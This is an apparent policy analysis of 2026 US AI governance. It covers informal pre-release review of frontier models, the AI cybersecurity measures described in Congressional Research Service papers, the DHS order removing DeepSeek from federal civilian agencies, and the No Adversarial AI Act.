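Adam Conner, of the progressive Center for American Progress, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. In August, he argued in the Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that no single step created a licensing regime, but that the Anthropic directive, OpenAI's limited release and the later clearance together amounted to one. Conner (2026) repeats the term in *The Many Open Questions*, in the national security law publication Lawfare, and asks which models the framework covers, who has seen it and whether it rules out sharing models with foreign governments.

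Some critics on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described an involuntary preapproval regime as early as June 26. The label fits June well, when one company lost access to its own market and the next waited for clearance. Whether it fits the months since August is less certain, because the rules are secret and OpenAI had, at least formally, agreed to a request.

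Conner sees this as the reason to legislate. He wants Congress to set clear requirements for frontier models and perhaps to let a president temporarily restrict one, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and a possible congressional override. His strongest point is that a statute would also bind the government. He argues that under the present arrangement, a president could secretly hold back one company's model and let a favored competitor release its own. There is also a legal reason to legislate. According to Just Security, a law and policy forum, the administration can't create a mandatory permit system without authority from an existing or new statute. The Commerce Department did use an existing statute against Anthropic, but Congress wrote that statute for exports.

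Supporters of keeping the framework voluntary mostly point to the harm government control could do. Stratfor warns that limits on releases could slow American developers and give Chinese rivals a victory. Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, told Semafor that the administration was heading for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) likewise fears that secret testing will become as prescriptive as licensing. On this view, the remedy for what happened in June is a review that companies can really refuse, under rules they can read. BGR, a lobbying firm with clients who would have to comply with anything stricter, calls the voluntary framework a workable starting point.

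These critics mainly object to the government deciding which models may be released. The option in the CRS paper is narrower, since Congress could require developers to test a model before release but let them decide whether to release it. That would address much of what Thierer and Cato fear, and it would cover developers who would otherwise decline. But Congress would still have to decide what happens when a model does badly in the tests and its developer wants to release it anyway.

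## AI in cyberattack and defense, and Chinese models in federal agencies

Besides the review of new models before release, Jaikaran's papers cover attackers who use AI, defenders who use it, and AI software that is itself a security risk. He discusses these topics across papers about particular government actions, and the Congressional Research Service (CRS) list of AI papers includes no general survey by him of AI in cybersecurity.

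### AI as a tool for attackers

In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the July 2026 paper on President Trump's order, Jaikaran and his co-authors write that the order frames AI as "both a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector". They assume the threat exists and don't estimate how much AI adds to what hackers could already do. Most of their discussion of attackers is about the government's response.

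As part of that response, Trump told the Justice Department to prosecute attackers under three criminal laws, which the Congressional Research Service lists. They cover identity fraud, computer hacking and wire fraud. All three laws long predate today's AI models, and prosecutors would have to prove the same things as before. An attacker's use of AI would affect only the priority they give the case. Prosecution also comes after the damage and does little about attackers in countries that won't extradite them, which makes the order's defensive measures important.

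### From flaw-finding pilots to a clearinghouse

Both presidents wanted to use AI to find software flaws before attackers do. In the 2023 order, Biden gave the Defense and Homeland Security departments 180 days to each complete a pilot project using AI to find and fix flaws in important government software and networks. Each then had 90 more days to tell the president's national security adviser what it had found and fixed.

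In July 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the Homeland Security pilot, reported that AI worked best alongside existing detection software and wasn't ready to replace it. CISA also found that some tools took analysts a long time to learn and improved the results very little.

Trump's 2026 order goes well beyond pilots. It includes wider use of AI-enabled defensive tools, grants for research on using AI to detect flaws, and the Treasury's clearinghouse, a central office that collects information on AI-related vulnerabilities and threats. Because the clearinghouse needs staff every year, the lack of a specific budget request for it is a bigger problem than it would be for a pilot, which ends with a report.

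CRS writes that the clearinghouse could strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure "if implemented with timely, actionable threat intelligence", but warns that federal systems full of sensitive data could become a target.

Better detection won't help much if repairs can't keep up. Software maintainers need time to check each report and write a fix, so AI that finds flaws faster could leave a larger backlog of unfixed flaws.

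Such a backlog would make the clearinghouse less useful, because even with a timely warning about an unfixed flaw, a hospital or water company can do little except watch the affected system more closely or take it offline. It would also make the clearinghouse more dangerous, because a database of unfixed flaws is far more useful to a thief than a database of repaired ones. CRS discusses the benefit and the danger separately and doesn't mention that both depend on how quickly maintainers make repairs.

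The grants are for detecting flaws, according to the paper, whereas Biden's pilots covered both finding and fixing them. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is to look for the grant money, so lawmakers who want the clearinghouse to work could ask it whether any of that money can pay for repairs.

### When the AI software is the risk

Attackers can also steal AI software or tamper with it. The paper covers this danger partly through National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, in which Trump told defense, energy and intelligence leaders to work with industry on the security of data centers and advanced AI. According to the paper, this work could include sharing information, joint testing and research, and technical support, and Congress may oversee it.

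The memorandum is about protecting AI that the government wants to use, whereas the government's worry with Chinese models is the AI itself and the people who made it. Jaikaran alone wrote the CRS paper on these models, *Removing PRC Artificial Intelligence Models from Federal Agencies* (IF13336). The paper opens with a notice about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued on October 20, 2026. CRS released the paper within four days of the notice, since Targeted News Service, which circulates government documents, listed it on October 24.

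The notice covers only DeepSeek, its affiliates and products that use its technology, although the title refers to Chinese models in general. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the notice made public an order dated July 24. In it, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products immediately, and to remove the ones they had or seek an exception. The order doesn't apply to the agencies' national security systems. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that it also doesn't stop private businesses or individuals from using DeepSeek.

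Most of the risks DHS cites come from DeepSeek's own apps and online service. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives the intelligence services wide access to private companies' systems. Users hand over personal information when they open an account, and a federal employee's prompts could reveal sensitive government work. DHS also cites outside research that found critical security flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

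These risks mostly disappear if an agency downloads a DeepSeek model and runs it on its own servers, because the prompts never reach the company. For models used this way, the main concern in the order is that they "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", which is much harder to check than where a server is located. The hardest question about the ban is whether this possibility justifies removing a model that runs entirely on American machines.

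### Existing powers and the obstacles to removal

Mullin used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Under this law, an interagency council studies whether a supplier is a national security risk and can recommend excluding its products. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that DHS can then issue orders for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for defense agencies, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies. The first order under the law came only in 2025.

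Congress also passed a law in December 2025 targeting the use of DeepSeek on intelligence agencies' national security systems, according to TechCrunch. ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, summarizes a provision of this kind that bars the DeepSeek application from those systems, including ones that contractors run, and requires the Director of National Intelligence to write standards for removing it. The provision makes exceptions for national security work and research.

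Finding the software is therefore a bigger obstacle than legal authority. The DHS order covers outside companies' products that use DeepSeek, and *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes these as a major tracking problem. An agency may have bought a customer-service tool from an American company without knowing which model it uses. Agencies' yearly lists of AI uses would help only if they recorded the model behind each product.

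Spending records are little help in finding Chinese models because anyone can download many of them for free. Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb and DoorDash told congressional investigators they had never paid a Chinese model developer. Yet DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 each to run. It estimated that replacing one model, which was embedded in a larger system, could take six months. Federal agencies may have far fewer Chinese models, but one embedded in an important system could take just as long to replace, and Mullin ordered removal "immediately".

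Agencies that need more time can ask CISA for an exception within 60 days of the order's issue, with a "compelling justification" such as the effect on a critical mission. The notice doesn't include a rule for counting the days. If they ran from July 24, the period ended on September 22, four weeks before DHS published the order, and an agency that learned in October that a supplier used DeepSeek was already too late to apply. Until an agency finishes removal, DHS encourages it to monitor its network traffic and flag unusual activity.

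Some agencies acted before any government-wide order. The Washington think tank FDD (2025) reports that the Navy and NASA had taken steps to prohibit DeepSeek by July 2025. NASA, at least, may therefore have less to remove.

### The No Adversarial AI Act

The DHS order names one company, and a later secretary could withdraw it. Representatives John Moolenaar, a Republican, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, introduced a broader bill in June 2025, the No Adversarial AI Act, which covers AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The bill had not passed by October 19, 2026. That day, Moolenaar praised the DHS order in the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026) and said the bill would build on it.

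| | DHS order | No Adversarial AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | DeepSeek, its affiliates and products that use its technology | AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| Who decides what to cover | Homeland Security Secretary, after the council's recommendation | The council, through a public list |
| Agencies' duty | Stop buying it and remove it immediately | Review listed AI and consider removing it |
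| Who approves exceptions | CISA | The head of the agency, with notice to Congress and OMB |

Congress Docket's *To protect the United States Government from foreign adversary AI* summarizes the bill's central provision, the public list. OMB would publish the list within 180 days of the bill becoming law, and the council would update it at least every 180 days. An owner could get a product removed by certifying that no foreign adversary had produced or developed it, if the council agreed.

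Agencies would have 90 days from enactment to review listed AI, so their review could be due three months before the list became public. The council would have a draft earlier. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–8*, Krishnamoorthi's 2025 attempt to add a similar measure to a larger bill, gave the council 60 days to draw up the list. Agencies could work from the council's draft, but their suppliers might not see it in time to say which of their products used a listed model.

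Updating the list twice a year may also be too slow, because developers release new models every few months. An American company can also modify a Chinese model and sell it under another name, so the council would have to decide how much a model must change before it counts as American. Listing developers as well as models would help with new releases, but not with products whose sellers hide where the model came from.

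Accounts of the bill differ on how strict it is. Moolenaar says it would ban all foreign adversary AI models from federal systems. The Star's *China-tied AI tools like DeepSeek face US federal ban over ‘threat’* (2025) reports that agencies couldn't buy or deploy listed tools without an exemption, such as one for research or critical functions. In Congress Docket's summary, however, each agency head must "review and consider" excluding and removing the tools, which would leave the decision with the agency.

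To get an exemption from the DHS order, an agency has to convince CISA. The bill would instead let the agency's head approve an exemption and require written notice to Congress and OMB. That would be quicker, and lawmakers would hear about each case, but nobody outside the agency would have to agree.

### The case for and against a ban

On November 20, 2026, a month after the DeepSeek notice, Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino published a joint report on Chinese models in American companies. Moolenaar chairs the House Select Committee on China, and Garbarino chairs the House Homeland Security Committee. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that they used hearings, agency advisories, classified briefings, and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor. The two chairs recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal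 contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

Their main argument for acting now is the history of Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecom equipment. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), a House committee warned about the two companies in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to spend billions of dollars to remove it. DoorDash's six-month estimate supports part of the comparison, since a model can become hard to remove once other software depends on it. But removing a model should usually cost much less, because crews don't have to replace equipment on cell towers.

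The chairmen also argue that Chinese developers owe much of their progress to capabilities taken from American models. In September 2026, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of doing this on a huge scale by training their own models on the answers of American ones. If true, the accusation is a good reason to penalize the companies, but it has little bearing on whether their models are safe for an agency to run. DHS didn't cite it in the order.

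A more relevant finding is that Chinese models' behavior and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". If so, testing a model before using it isn't enough to protect an agency, and avoiding the model is a reasonable precaution. But the same argument applies to any model whose maker an agency has reason to distrust. The chairmen write that the models "can" differ, which is weaker than showing that a particular Chinese model contains something harmful.

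Cost and quality are arguments against a broad ban. The chairmen themselves found that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best American ones, and that the United States has no competitive alternative of the same kind. Airbnb runs modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning also objected, accusing Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security", TechCrunch reported.

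The cost argument is weaker for federal agencies than for companies. Agencies hold more sensitive data and can pay for American models, so a ban limited to government systems would have a smaller downside. Research is the best reason for exemptions. CISA and the National Security Agency can't look for hidden behavior in Chinese models without running them, and the results would help the American companies that continue to use the models.
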